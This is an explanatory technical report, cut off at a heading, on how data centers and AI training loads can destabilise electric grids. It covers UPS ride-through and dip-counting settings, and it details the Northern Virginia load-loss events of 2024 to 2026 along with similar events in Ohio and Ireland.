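# Sudden data center load loss and AI training power swings as risks to grid stability

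## How grids stay in balance and what a data center draws from them

Large data centers can endanger an electric grid in two ways. One is load loss, a sudden, unplanned fall in the power that customers draw. When a short circuit on a transmission line makes the voltage dip, protective equipment inside a data center can switch its servers to batteries and backup generators within seconds. The servers keep running, but the grid loses their demand while power stations are still producing as much as before. In July 2026, the grid in Virginia lost about 3,800 MW of demand this way, the largest such event in the history of the grid operator PJM, according to *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026).

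The other risk is a power swing. Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips that compute in sync, so their power draw rises and falls together, and it can do so at frequencies at which grids and generator shafts naturally oscillate. Instruments in Virginia have recorded an oscillation of this kind. But most research on how these swings could affect a grid is based on simulation, and Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, found that nearly all of the simulations use load profiles that are synthetic or inferred from computing telemetry.

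Several bodies share responsibility for the North American grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets in the United States. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards, which are binding in the United States only after FERC approves them. Grid operators balance supply and demand in real time and plan the network. PJM does this for 67 million people from the mid-Atlantic coast to Illinois, and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) does it for most of Texas. Utilities such as Dominion Energy, in Virginia, own the lines and substations and connect customers to them.

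### Frequency, inertia and governors

A grid's wires store almost no electricity, so the power that generators supply must equal, from moment to moment, what customers use plus what is lost along the way. The grid's frequency shows whether supply and demand match. Most large power stations use synchronous generators, whose heavy rotors turn in step with the grid's alternating voltage, which completes 60 cycles a second (60 hertz, or Hz) in North America and 50 in Europe. If demand falls while the turbines deliver the same power, the surplus energy speeds up the rotors and the frequency rises. If a power station fails, the remaining rotors give up energy and slow down, and the frequency falls. All synchronous generators in an interconnection turn together, so the frequency is nearly the same throughout it. PJM is part of the Eastern Interconnection, while ERCOT's grid is a separate, much smaller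 interconnection.

The energy in the spinning rotors is the grid's inertia. It cannot prevent a change of frequency, but it slows the change down. In the first instant after an imbalance the rate of change of frequency (RoCoF) is

RoCoF = f₀ × ΔP / (2E),

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the surplus or shortfall of power, and E the kinetic energy of all the rotors. Take a sudden surplus of 3 GW on a 60 Hz grid. With 300 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy the frequency starts to climb at 0.3 Hz per second, and with 1,500 gigawatt-seconds at only 0.06. (The numbers are illustrative.) The same loss of demand is therefore a bigger disturbance on a small grid than on a large one. Wind farms, solar farms and batteries connect through electronic inverters, which contribute no inertia unless their designers program an equivalent response.

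Governors act next, over a few seconds. These controllers open or close a turbine's valves as its speed changes. At a common setting, a 5% change in frequency (3 Hz) would move a generator through its entire output range, so a rise of 0.3 Hz cuts output by about a tenth of the machine's rating. Governors stop the frequency from drifting but do not return it to 60 Hz. The grid operator does that by sending new instructions to power stations. ERCOT (2025) describes two layers of such control, one that corrects the frequency every four seconds and one that recalculates the cheapest secure dispatch every five minutes. After a load loss, these controls work only if generators can reduce their output, and a commentary in POWER Magazine points out that machines already at minimum output cannot.

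### Voltage and reactive power

Frequency reflects the balance of a whole interconnection, but voltage is local. Engineers usually state voltage in per unit (pu), as a fraction of its normal value. A 230 kV line that has sagged to 92 kV is at 0.4 pu.

Voltage depends heavily on reactive power. In an alternating-current system, the magnetic and electric fields around motors, transformers and lines take up energy and return it twice in every cycle. Reactive power is the size of this back-and-forth flow, measured in megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAR). It delivers no net energy, but voltage falls in a region that has too little of it and rises in one that has too much. Motors, transformers and heavily loaded lines absorb reactive power, while capacitors and lightly loaded lines supply it. Because reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, operators have to correct a surplus or shortage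 close to where it arises.

A load loss raises voltage as well as frequency because the lines that fed the load now carry little current and absorb less reactive power, while the capacitor banks that had been supporting the voltage are still connected. Operators can switch out capacitors and switch in reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, and nearby generators can absorb some too. Dominion's preliminary findings on the July 2026 event, which it presented to PJM's Operating Committee, describe all three responses, with one generator near the data centers absorbing 266 MVAR.

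### Faults and reclosing

A load loss usually starts with a fault, which is a short circuit, broken wire or similar failure on the grid. Lightning, branches and worn hardware routinely cause faults. During a short circuit, a very large current flows into it and the voltage at that spot collapses. The voltage dip is shallower farther away, but it reaches every customer in the area at the same instant.

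Protective relays detect the fault and open circuit breakers at both ends of the line. If they work as designed, the fault is "normally cleared", usually within a tenth of a second. On the Virginia line that failed in July 2026, the breakers took two to three cycles, or 33 to 50 milliseconds, to interrupt a current of 28,800 amperes. The voltage recovers as soon as the line is disconnected, and a properly planned grid keeps running without it.

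Most faults on overhead lines are temporary. Lightning, for example, leaves an arc that goes out once the power is off, and the line can then be used again. Utilities therefore rely on automatic reclosing, in which breakers re-energize the line after a pause. If the fault is still there, they trip again, and nearby customers get another voltage dip. The Virginia line had a permanent fault because a conductor had pulled out of its fitting. Its breakers reclosed at once, tried again from each end some 15 to 20 seconds later, and made a last attempt from each end after another minute before locking out. The sequence involved no malfunction, but it caused half a dozen voltage dips in the area in less than 90 seconds.

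### Why planners prepared for lost generation

Grid planners have long prepared for the sudden failure of the largest power station or the line that carries its output. Such a failure can instantly remove a thousand megawatts or more, so operators keep reserves ready to replace it. If frequency still falls too far, relays disconnect blocks of customers to keep power on for the rest. Planners had little reason to take similar precautions against a sudden loss of demand, because demand was spread across millions of separately controlled appliances, motors and lamps. Apart from a few big factories, no single customer was large enough to affect the whole grid. A storm or failed substation could cut off a town, but planners could work out which customers would lose power, since they were the ones supplied through the failed equipment.

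Grid planning standards test whether a fault forces the grid to drop customers it should have kept. The category they use for this, "non-consequential load loss", excludes load that customers' own equipment disconnects, as happens when data centers switch to backup power. A utility could pass the test and still lose a thousand megawatts. *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), NERC's alert to the companies that plan and run the grid, reports that NERC surveyed the industry and found that companies "generally did not have sufficient processes, procedures, or methods" for such loads. Planning studies had not predicted the load losses that NERC has analyzed since 2022, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' briefing on the alert, *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

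### A data center seen from the grid

Data centers differ from older customers most obviously in size. ERCOT (2026) classes a site above 75 MW as a large user, which it equates to the demand of 18,750 homes at peak hours, and many proposed sites are far bigger. Henry reports in *Large Load Update* that by October 2025 developers had asked to connect 80 projects in Texas of more than 1,000 MW each, the output of a large nuclear reactor.

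Most of the power a data center draws goes to computing. Power usage effectiveness measures this as the energy the whole facility uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes values of 1.1 to 1.2 for AI sites, which means cooling and the electrical losses ahead of the servers take about 9% to 17% of the total. The paper puts the draw of one Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 rack at 190 to 230 kW, so a 1,000 MW site could power about 4,000 of them.

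Power from the transmission line passes through transformers, switchgear, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) and the servers' own power supplies before it reaches the chips. When the grid voltage is abnormal, the UPS feeds the servers from stored energy, usually batteries. This lasts long enough for backup generators, most of them diesel, to start and take over, and they can run for as long as they have fuel. Owners buy this equipment because even a brief interruption can crash servers and destroy work in progress. They have set it to protect the computing, so they consider a transfer to backup power successful if it disturbs no server, whatever its effect on the grid.

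Most of the load also connects to the grid through electronics. Server power supplies hold their output steady, and cooling fans and pumps increasingly run through electronic drives. A facility's response to a voltage dip therefore depends largely on control settings, whereas a conventional motor's response depends on physics that planners know well. Cheerla and Yogarathnam note that owners often do not disclose these settings and can change them with a firmware update.

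### Four kinds of computational load

NERC uses the term computational load for all demand from servers, storage and networking equipment. The term covers businesses whose loads behave quite differently on the grid.

AI training runs thousands of accelerators, the specialized chips that do the arithmetic, at or near full power for days to months. Meta used 16,000 of them to train its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Mughees and colleagues write that such a job, averaged over an hour, resembles a large and fairly steady industrial load. Its power varies within seconds, however, because the chips pause together to exchange results or save their progress, and the site's power can then fall toward 20% to 25% of its maximum.

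AI inference is the use of a trained model to answer requests. Its power demand follows user activity, with daily and weekly cycles and irregular bursts. Operators can seldom postpone the work because users are waiting for answers. Demand from cloud computing, which includes websites, databases, storage and business software, also follows user activity. But a cloud data center runs many unrelated jobs whose ups and downs largely cancel, so its total demand changes slowly and is unlikely to cause power swings. Cloud data centers can still disconnect from the grid during a voltage dip, because they have the same kind of UPS and generators as AI data centers.

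Cryptocurrency mines run simple, repetitive calculations at constant power. A mine that stops loses income but no unfinished work, so miners spend much less on backup supply than data center operators do and often agree to shut down when power is scarce. Mines account for most of the recorded load losses in Texas, while most of those in PJM and Ireland involve data centers. Cheerla and Yogarathnam caution that findings about a mine's protection may not apply to a data center. NERC wants planners to restudy a site if its owner converts it, for instance from mining to AI training.

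### How much is connected, and how much is coming

PJM already serves around 10 GW of computational load at sites of 50 MW or more and expects to add up to 30 GW by 2030, according to PJM (2026). For comparison, its total demand on the July morning of the Virginia event was just under 100 GW. PJM forecasts that peak demand will rise by about 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with roughly 30 GW of that from data centers, according to POWER Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*.

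The Texas figures need more care because they cover large users of every kind and because approved, operating and requested load differ widely. By June 2026, ERCOT had approved 8.926 GW to draw power, but the sum of each site's highest use that month was 3.966 GW (ERCOT, 2026). Requests to connect exceeded 438 GW by the middle of the year, nearly 90% of them from data centers. That is almost five times the Texas grid's record demand of 91.308 GW, set on July 22, 2026, and no one expects developers to build it all. In the spring, the sponsors of 321 GW out of 445.8 GW had not yet submitted any studies (ERCOT, 2026). *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years* (Cobler, 2026) reports that ERCOT expects total peak demand to reach roughly 175 GW by 2032, with population and industry contributing to the rise. Even that forecast may be too high, because five days after ERCOT's chief executive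 presented it to state senators, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on all new data center connections to the ERCOT grid. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) takes its figure for the projects that the accompanying audit could delay from an estimate by the research firm BNEF.

Data centers are also more tightly clustered than regional totals show. In Dominion's territory, where total demand has peaked at about 25,200 MW, data centers have drawn up to 4,248 MW around Loudoun County and up to 2,186 MW in neighboring Prince William County, though not necessarily at the same hour. A fault on one line in this area can cause a voltage dip in both counties.

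## Why a routine fault makes data centers leave the grid

When a fault makes the voltage dip, a data center's own equipment switches the servers to stored energy and is slow to switch them back. A fault that lasts a twentieth of a second can therefore remove the facility's demand from the grid for ten seconds, half an hour or several hours, depending on which controls act.

### From the transmission line to the chip

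*Large Loads*, a 2026 report by Meier, Wright and colleagues for the nonprofit Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), describes the conventional layout of a data center's power system. A substation transformer steps the transmission voltage down to roughly 11 to 15 kV for distribution around the site, and the backup generators connect at this level. Smaller transformers then lower the voltage to between 400 and 600 V. The power passes through the UPS to the server racks, where power supplies convert it to direct current (DC) at 54 V.

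Transformers store almost no energy, so a voltage dip passes through them at once, though its shape can change. With a common winding arrangement, a deep dip on one of the line's three phases becomes shallower dips on two. Losses inside the facility also affect the voltage, and Cheerla and Yogarathnam note that equipment may receive a worse voltage than a meter at the point of interconnection indicates.

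The UPS is the first stage that reacts. Most large sites use a double-conversion design, in which a rectifier turns the incoming alternating current into DC and an inverter turns it back into clean alternating current for the servers. A battery sits on the DC link between them. The servers need the same power whatever the grid voltage is, so the rectifier has to draw more current as the voltage falls:

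I = P / V,

with all three in per unit. Measurements bear this out. When a fault halved the voltage at a data center of about 200 MW in the western United States, the current at a main switchboard doubled from 1,400 to 2,800 amperes, according to a record that Cheerla and Yogarathnam cite. That site stayed connected.

Many uninterruptible power supplies cannot draw full power from the grid during a deep voltage dip, because the semiconductors in their rectifiers can carry only so much current. *Considerations for Modeling Data Centers* (Dharmawardena, 2025) puts the limit at about 1.2 times the rated current. A fully loaded unit therefore cannot get all its power from the grid when the voltage is below about 0.83 pu (1 divided by 1.2). At half load, the same unit could in principle do so down to about 0.42 pu. When the rectifier reaches its current limit, the voltage on the DC link starts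 to sag, the rectifier shuts off and the battery takes over.

In a deep voltage dip, a UPS has to switch to its battery long before the fault clears. Dharmawardena, an engineer at NERC, says the DC link's own capacitors can sustain it for less than a quarter of a cycle, or about 4 milliseconds (ms). The utility's breakers take two or three cycles to clear the fault, so if the UPS waited for them, its servers would lose power.

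The drives that run a data center's cooling fans and pumps have their own trip settings, and if the cooling stops for long, the servers have to stop too. Meier and colleagues describe a cryptocurrency mine that tripped three times because its drives could not tolerate a 60% voltage drop on one phase. Changing the drives' settings solved the problem.

Designers of AI data centers are rearranging this power chain. Racks could need more than 500 kW each by 2030, and some new layouts distribute power at 400 or 800 V DC, either from a cabinet beside the racks or from one large converter for the whole building. The site's response to a voltage dip would then depend mainly on that converter and any storage attached to it.

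### What the grid sees of each UPS design

The same voltage dip changes a facility's demand on the grid differently depending on how the facility draws on its stored energy. The table is based on Cheerla and Yogarathnam and on NERC's January 2025 *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

| Design | What the grid sees during a dip | How the load returns |
|---|---|---|
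| Double-conversion UPS | Constant power and rising current, then almost no demand once the battery takes over | Automatically, after a delay and a ramp |
| Eco-mode UPS | The servers' own power supplies, until the UPS takes over within a few ms | Automatically, once the voltage is normal |
| Rack batteries | The rack power supplies, until local batteries take over | Automatically, once the voltage is normal |
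| Diesel rotary UPS | Immediate loss of the load | Usually by hand |

In eco mode, power bypasses the two conversion stages of a double-conversion UPS to save energy, and the UPS intervenes only when it detects a disturbance. An operator can change modes without changing hardware, so the same building can respond differently to identical voltage dips depending on the mode.

Rack batteries do the same job as a central UPS on a smaller scale. According to NERC, a rack unit supplies 3 to 4 kW and a central UPS supplies 2 to 5 MW. Rack batteries sit on the low-voltage DC side and can keep it powered for tens of seconds.

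A diesel rotary UPS stores energy in a heavy spinning flywheel instead of a battery. When the voltage dips, the flywheel drives a generator while a clutch connects a diesel engine. The engine has to start before the flywheel slows down, so it starts at every transfer, even if the grid voltage recovers within 50 ms. Staff then usually have to return the load to the grid manually.

Some sites, including most cryptocurrency mines, have no UPS for their servers. Meier and colleagues write that AI training centers typically don't have one either, because a training job can restart from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its progress. Sites that mix training with other work may still have one. Without a UPS, the dip reaches the server power supply directly.

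### How long a server can run on its capacitors

A server power supply contains a capacitor that keeps the server going through very short interruptions. How long it lasts follows from the energy in a capacitor, ½CV²:

t = C(V₀² − V_min²) / (2P),

where C is the capacitance, V₀ the normal voltage across the capacitor, V_min the lowest voltage at which the next converter still works, and P the power the server draws. The formula assumes that nothing comes in from the grid during the dip.

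As an illustration, a 3 kW server power supply might have a 1,700-microfarad capacitor that normally sits at 400 V and can fall to 300 V before the server crashes. At full load, the capacitor alone can power the server for 0.0017 × (400² − 300²) / (2 × 3,000) seconds, or about 20 ms. At half load, it can do so for about 40 ms. The voltage dips in Virginia on July 10, 2024 lasted between 42 and 66 ms, so this server would have crashed at full load and probably at half load too. Riding out a 66 ms dip at full load would take a capacitor more than three times as large.

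Some power supplies do worse than this example. Meier and colleagues describe a laboratory test in which the power supply of a common Bitcoin-mining machine lasted 9.5 ms without voltage, though it ran continuously at 66% of its rated voltage. Larger capacitors would let it last longer without voltage, but miners are unlikely to pay for them.

The capacitor's purpose is roughly to keep the equipment running until an eco-mode UPS takes over, and 20 milliseconds is enough for that. Lasting through a whole fault requires a battery or some continuing supply from the grid.

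### Where the trip thresholds come from

The figure of 20 ms comes from the ITIC curve, a chart from the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. It shows how far and for how long the voltage can depart from normal before computing equipment may shut down or suffer damage. Equipment that follows the curve tolerates a complete loss of voltage for 20 ms, 0.7 pu for half a second and 0.8 pu for ten seconds, and runs indefinitely at 0.9 pu. Most data center equipment follows the curve, according to Meier and colleagues, and a site typically switches to backup power when the grid voltage falls outside it.

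The curve describes what a server needs at its own terminals and was never meant as a rule for the grid. EPRI Journal (2026), the magazine of the Electric Power Research Institute, points out that such equipment standards do not map consistently onto what utilities require. Dharmawardena treats the curve as the minimum that a UPS must deliver at its output and warns against reading it as the ride-through curve of a whole data center.

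The rectifier matters more on the input side. Schneider Electric, a large UPS manufacturer, presented the settings of one of its product families at NERC's *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026). With the older firmware, these units can draw all their power from the grid indefinitely while the input voltage is above 0.85 pu. Between 0.5 and 0.85 pu, they stay on the grid only if their load is light enough to avoid the current limit. One model stops drawing grid power at 0.63 pu regardless of load, even if only one phase falls that far.

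Planners seldom know these settings, so they use a rule of thumb. Cheerla and Yogarathnam cite guidance to assume that a data center switches to backup power for the rest of the simulation if voltage drops below 0.7 pu for 20 ms or more. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, writes in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that ERCOT's default threshold is 0.75 pu.

### The rules for leaving and returning

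In its simplest form the transfer rule has two settings. A UPS leaves the grid when the voltage has stayed below a threshold V_d for a time T_d. It comes back after the voltage has stayed above a second threshold V_r for a time T_r, and it then picks up its load gradually:

P(t) = min{P₀, R(t − t_r)},

where P₀ is the demand before the dip, R the ramp rate and t_r the moment of reconnection.

For a generic model of its units, Schneider suggests that a unit leaves the grid after 3 ms below 0.5 pu, returns after one second above 0.5 pu, and then ramps up at 10% of rated power per second. If the voltage dips to 0.4 pu for 42 ms, a fully loaded unit leaves after 3 ms, waits one second after the voltage recovers, and takes ten more seconds to reach full demand. The grid therefore loses some or all of this load for about eleven seconds, more than 250 times as long as the dip. Other units can be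 faster or slower, and Dharmawardena gives a delay of 0.68 to 3 seconds and a ramp of 1 to 30 seconds.

If the voltage stays low, the site has to start its generators before the batteries run out. UPS batteries typically last one to two minutes at hyperscale sites (very large sites that usually serve a single company), five minutes at cloud and shared data centers, and 10 to 15 minutes at sites that serve financial firms. Once the generators take over, they normally have to run for at least 20 to 30 minutes, so the site cannot return to the grid immediately.

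In many facilities, the control logic also counts voltage dips and switches the facility to backup power after a set number within a set time. NERC found that three dips in one minute is a typical setting. The facility then stays on backup until someone reconnects it by hand, even if the grid voltage has recovered. This is why the July 10 fault caused a load loss that lasted for hours.

### Virginia, July 10, 2024

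At about 7 p.m. a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia. Arresters protect equipment by diverting voltage surges to the ground, and this one left a permanent short circuit. The line's controls were set for three rounds of automatic reclosing. In the first, both ends reclosed together, and in the other two they reclosed a few seconds apart, so that with the original fault the area had six dips in 82 seconds. NERC recorded each one:

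| Dip | Seconds after the first | Cause | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Arrester fails | 42 ms |
| 2 | 0.5 | Both ends reclose at once | 66 ms |
| 3 | 15.9 | End A, second attempt | 58 ms |
| 4 | 21.3 | End B, second attempt | 50 ms |
| 5 | 76.2 | End A, third attempt | 66 ms |
| 6 | 81.7 | End B, third attempt | 59 ms |

The voltage fell to between 0.25 and 0.40 pu each time, and the protection cleared every fault correctly. Even so, about 1,500 MW of load disconnected, all of it at data centers and none of it by the utility's equipment. About 1,260 MW of that dropped off at the third dip, some 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off for hours.

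At first, investigators did not understand why the load stayed off the grid so long, since a battery UPS normally brings its load back within seconds. According to *Data Center Event*, a NERC presentation (Bauer, 2025), the explanation came from a call with the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, whose members said that their facilities lock out after a certain number of disturbances.

The timestamps show that the two schemes were poorly matched. A counter set to three dips in a minute reached its limit at 15.9 seconds, before the line locked out and the dips stopped. If it had counted the first two dips as one because they came only half a second apart, it would still have reached three at 21.3 seconds. A limit of five would never have been reached, because no 60-second period contained more than four dips.

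The planners' rule of thumb fits this event poorly. All six dips were deeper than 0.7 pu and longer than 20 ms, so under the rule the data centers would have switched to backup power at the first dip and stayed there. The rule would have predicted a large loss, but at the wrong time, and would not have shown that the reclosing sequence mattered.

Dominion has since put meters at the points of interconnection of 51 data centers, and its slides at the NERC conference show that responses varied widely, even between two sites served by the same substation. Some data centers rode through without transferring to backup power, regardless of how close they were to the fault. Within some companies, facilities responded differently to similar voltage dips.

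### Why sensible settings add up to a large load loss

Savalia argues that no individual setting was wrong. Owners set their equipment to transfer to battery early because a transfer costs them next to nothing and a crashed rack can be very expensive. Counting dips is also defensible, because every transfer uses some of a battery that may last only a minute or two, and a third dip within a minute is a fair sign of more trouble. Starting the generators while the batteries still hold charge is the cautious choice. Leaving the return to staff means someone checks the supply before relying on it again. If the UPS is returning to a generator, a slow ramp puts less strain on it.

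The utility also had good reason to reclose its line, but nobody had coordinated the two schemes. Protection engineers normally grade their devices so that the one nearest a fault acts first and the others wait a few cycles. Data centers contain thousands of nearly identical devices that monitor the same voltage and have no such order. Savalia blames the industry's habit of copying reference designs from campus to campus, and also asks utilities to publish their reclosing sequences, since data center engineers cannot coordinate with an undisclosed sequence.

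The July event involved about 60 data center load points at 25 to 30 substations, each losing between 2 and 85 MW. Most of that demand dropped at the same voltage dip, which is hard to explain unless many sites shared the same counting rule. But Dominion's meters show that sites still differed considerably in their responses, so a planner who knows how one site responds cannot be sure how a neighboring site will.

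ESIG's *Large Load Disturbance Events* compares today's data centers to generators in the 2003 North American blackout, when protection settings that were each reasonable on their own disconnected a large amount of generation from the grid at once.

AI training could also spread a loss of load from one site to others. If one job runs across several data centers and a fault knocks out one of them, the others have to pause, and their demand falls even though their own voltage never dipped. Meier and colleagues raise this as a risk but do not report a case of it.

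### What owners and manufacturers have changed

Some owners have since made their counters less sensitive. Cheerla and Yogarathnam describe facilities that now count only dips longer than six cycles (100 ms) and below 0.85 pu. None of the six dips of July 10 lasted longer than that, so none would have counted, and the 1,260 MW would probably have come back within seconds or minutes. However, the change does not prevent the first transfer to battery, and a fault that took longer than 100 ms to clear would still count.

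Schneider's new firmware targets the short absences. When the voltage is between 0.5 and 0.85 pu, the updated units draw on both the grid and the battery for at least five seconds. Between 0.15 and 0.5 pu, they run from the battery but stay ready to return, and if the voltage recovers within 1.5 seconds, they are back at 90% of their load 0.3 seconds later. If the voltage at the UPS matched what NERC recorded on the line, every dip on July 10 would fall in this lower range, and each loss of demand would last well under half a second instead of about eleven seconds.

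Dominion has also added the July sequence to its connection requirements, so large customers must now ride through six dips of 50 to 70 ms without switching to long-term backup. Older buildings are harder to fix. Savalia expects some to need only new settings, and others to need firmware that their vendors never designed for this purpose or a redesign that takes years. Savalia says "the capability is not there" in some of the installed equipment. Two years after the arrester failed, a single line fault in the same area caused more than twice as much load to disconnect.

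## The recorded load losses, 2022 to 2026

Public records describe 44 load losses since 2022, the largest in July 2026. Cheerla and Yogarathnam compiled the fullest list in November 2026, mainly from a draft white paper by a NERC working group. Five of the losses happened in Virginia, three in Ohio, four in Ireland and 32 in Texas. The table adds return times that Dominion reported at NERC's February 2026 conference, and details from the *Report on the Evaluation of Cybersecurity* (2025) by the state utility regulator, the Virginia State Corporation Commission.

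| Date | Place | Trigger | Load lost | Time to return | Kind of load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2025 | Ireland, four events | One-phase faults at 220 kV | 74–387 MW | Not given | Data centers |
| 2023–2026 | Texas, 32 events | Grid faults | 100 MW or more each | 5 minutes to 2 hours in one event | Mines in 28 events, mostly industry in the rest |
| July 10, 2024 | Northern Virginia | Failed arrester, 230 kV | 1,500 MW | Over 3 hours | Data centers |
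| February 17, 2025 | Northern Virginia | Tree strike, 230 kV | 1,500–1,800 MW | Over 3 hours | Data centers |
| February–March 2025 | Ohio, three events | 138 kV faults | 428, 227 and 25 MW | Not given | Data centers |
| May 3, 2025 | Northern Virginia | Two-phase fault | 540 MW | 15–20 minutes | Data centers |
| June 19, 2025 | Northern Virginia | Three-phase fault on the line that failed in February | 1,300 MW | Mostly 20–90 seconds | Data centers |
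| July 22, 2026 | Northern Virginia | Conductor failure, 230 kV | 3,800 MW | Within 30 minutes | Data centers |

### July 22, 2026

On a Wednesday morning, a conductor on a 230 kV line pulled out of its metal sleeve just outside a substation in Northern Virginia and caused a short circuit between two phases. Dominion's engineers think the sleeve had overheated because workers had tightened the bolts on an adjoining connection incorrectly. The breakers cleared the fault as designed. The timeline that Dominion presented alongside Wharton's slides gives this sequence:

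| Time (a.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:56:09 | The line trips, recloses at once and trips again |
| 7:56:25 and 7:56:30 | Each end recloses and trips |
| 7:56:33 | 2,970 MW of load drops off |
| 7:57:25 and 7:57:30 | Each end recloses for the last time and locks out |
| 7:57:40 | Another 1,099 MW drops off |
| 7:57:40 to 7:58:14 | Capacitor banks at three substations disconnect |
| 7:59:05 and 7:59:55 | Two reactors connect to lower the voltage |

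PJM attributes the second drop to the first. Losing 2,970 MW raised the voltage across the area, and protective equipment at other data centers responded by switching them to backup power too.

Alternatively, repeated voltage dips may have caused part of the 1,099 MW loss. The last two reclosing attempts, each with its own dip, came 15 and 10 seconds before the second drop. In its preliminary conclusions, Dominion says only that data centers left the grid "during the reclosing events". The cause matters for prevention because equipment that better tolerates low voltage would not stop a chain of transfers triggered by high voltage. Dominion also found that one data center had fed current into the fault from its own side three times. The utility scheduled a formal root-cause analysis of the line failure for September 2026.

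Much of the surplus power flowed to PJM's neighbors, raising net exports from 2,119 to 5,304 MW in half a minute. The frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz. PJM told power stations to reduce their output. A region's area control error is the gap between its actual and scheduled exchange of power with its neighbors, adjusted for frequency. PJM brought this error back inside the permitted range within nine minutes, and NERC's standard allows 30. The data centers returned to the grid within half an hour.

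PJM reported no significant effect on reliability, but Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its Operating Committee, did not consider the data centers' behavior acceptable. He said the fault had cleared normally and the data centers "should not disconnect from the grid."

### Why the totals for July 2026 differ

The published totals differ because they measure different things:

| Measurement | Before | After | Change |
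|---|---|---|---|
| Demand in all of PJM | 99,984 MW | 96,205 MW | −3,779 MW |
| Demand in Dominion's zone | 17,448 MW | 13,579 MW | −3,869 MW |
| PJM's area control error | −246 MW | 3,928 MW | +4,174 MW |
| Sum of the two drops in Dominion's timeline | – | – | −4,069 MW |

PJM's total is a net figure for its whole region, so it includes other customers' changes in demand at the same time. A 90 MW rise in demand outside Dominion's zone, less than 0.1% of the PJM total, would explain the difference between the first two rows.

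The 3,928 MW that some accounts give as the size of the event is the peak area control error, not a measurement of lost load. It includes the frequency adjustment, and because the error started slightly negative, it rose by more than 3,928 MW.

The two drops add up to more than the fall in the zone's demand, perhaps because some data centers in the first group had returned to grid power before the second group disconnected. The 67 seconds between the drops would have been long enough for many battery-backed sites to do so.

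The timestamps also conflict. PJM's demand had already fallen by 3,779 MW at 7:56:45, but Dominion's timeline shows a loss of only 2,970 MW at that time and places the second drop 55 seconds later. At least one set of readings must have reached the control room late or carried the wrong time. Given these discrepancies, the evidence supports no figure more precise than "about 3,800 MW".

Some early reports gave lower figures. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) put the loss at roughly 3,000 MW, and Savalia's commentary in *Power Magazine* put it at more than 3,000 MW. Both figures are close to the size of the first drop alone.

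Utility Dive calculated that PJM lost about 3.8% of its demand. Dominion's zone lost 22%.

### Virginia in 2025

On February 17, 2025, a tree struck a 230 kV line. Dominion told the Virginia State Corporation Commission that data centers had dropped 1,800 MW of load, while PJM puts the loss at about 1,500 MW. A year later, Dominion's slides gave 1,700 MW as the largest loss in any of its events to that date. The sources do not explain why these figures differ. The gap between the first two, about 300 MW, is larger than two of the three Ohio losses.

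The reductions involved 44 transformers at 18 substations. As in July 2024, most of the load disconnected after the third voltage dip and stayed off the grid for more than three hours. But this fault took 5.9 cycles (98 ms) to clear, longer than any of the 2024 dips and longer than the 50 to 70 ms in Dominion's ride-through requirement. Dominion had based that range on five years of clearing times. The newer counters that ignore dips of up to 100 ms would have ignored this one, which was less than 2 ms below their limit.

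The May 3 loss was smaller. A fault between two phases caused three voltage dips in about a second, and roughly 540 MW of load disconnected from the grid for 15 to 20 minutes.

On June 19, the line that the tree had hit in February failed again. About 1,300 MW of load at 20 facilities transferred to backup power, but this time the data centers returned to grid power within 20 to 90 seconds, according to the regulator's report. Dominion attributes the faster return to trip settings its customers had adjusted after the earlier events.

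The two faults make a useful comparison because they happened on the same line four months apart, although February's involved one phase and caused four dips, whereas June's began on all three phases. The load losses differed much more in duration than in size, as one would expect if owners had changed how their equipment reconnects to the grid but not when it disconnects. The July 2026 loss lasted up to 30 minutes, so either some sites had not adopted the faster reconnection settings or the settings did not work as well in a sequence of six dips.

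### The site that reacted more to the milder dip

Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that one site in Dominion's territory lost more load during the shallower of two voltage sags. On May 3, the voltage on the site's worst phase fell to 0.7205 pu for 67 ms, and the site dropped about 20% of its load. On June 19, the voltage fell to 0.7538 pu for 75 ms, and the site dropped all of its load.

A timer could explain this. If the equipment transferred only after, say, 70 ms of low voltage, the June dip would have lasted long enough to trigger a transfer, but the May dip would not. The owner may also have changed the settings between the two events. Or the two voltages may not be comparable, because each describes only the worst phase. The May fault involved two phases and the June fault began on all three, so the June dip may have been more severe for the site as a whole.

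If any of these explanations is right, a planner can't predict what a site will do from the depth of a dip alone. The planner would also need to know the dip's duration, the voltage on each phase and the settings in force that day.

### Ohio and Ireland

The Ohio losses happened on the grid of American Electric Power (AEP), a large utility, in February and March 2025. In each case, a 138 kV line faulted and an attempt to reclose it failed. The largest loss was 428 of 814 MW. Dip counting was decisive here too, so the practice is not limited to Virginia. One AEP site had four dips below 0.9 pu but kept drawing power because its controls counted them differently.

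EirGrid, which operates Ireland's transmission grid, lost between 74 and 387 MW of data center load in each of four events from 2022 to 2025. Each event began with a short circuit from one phase to the ground, which usually disturbs the overall voltage less than any other kind of fault. The losses were smaller than Virginia's, but the Irish grid is also small, and its frequency changed by as much as 0.26 Hz per second.

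The losses in the three places are more alike when measured as a share of nearby data center load, and in each place a single fault has removed more than half of that load. Ireland lost 52% of its connected data center load in its worst event, and the largest Ohio loss was 53%. The 3,869 MW lost in Dominion's zone in July 2026 equals 60% of the highest demand recorded in the Loudoun and Prince William clusters together. The true share may have been higher, since the clusters were probably not both at their maximum that morning.

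### Cryptocurrency mines in Texas

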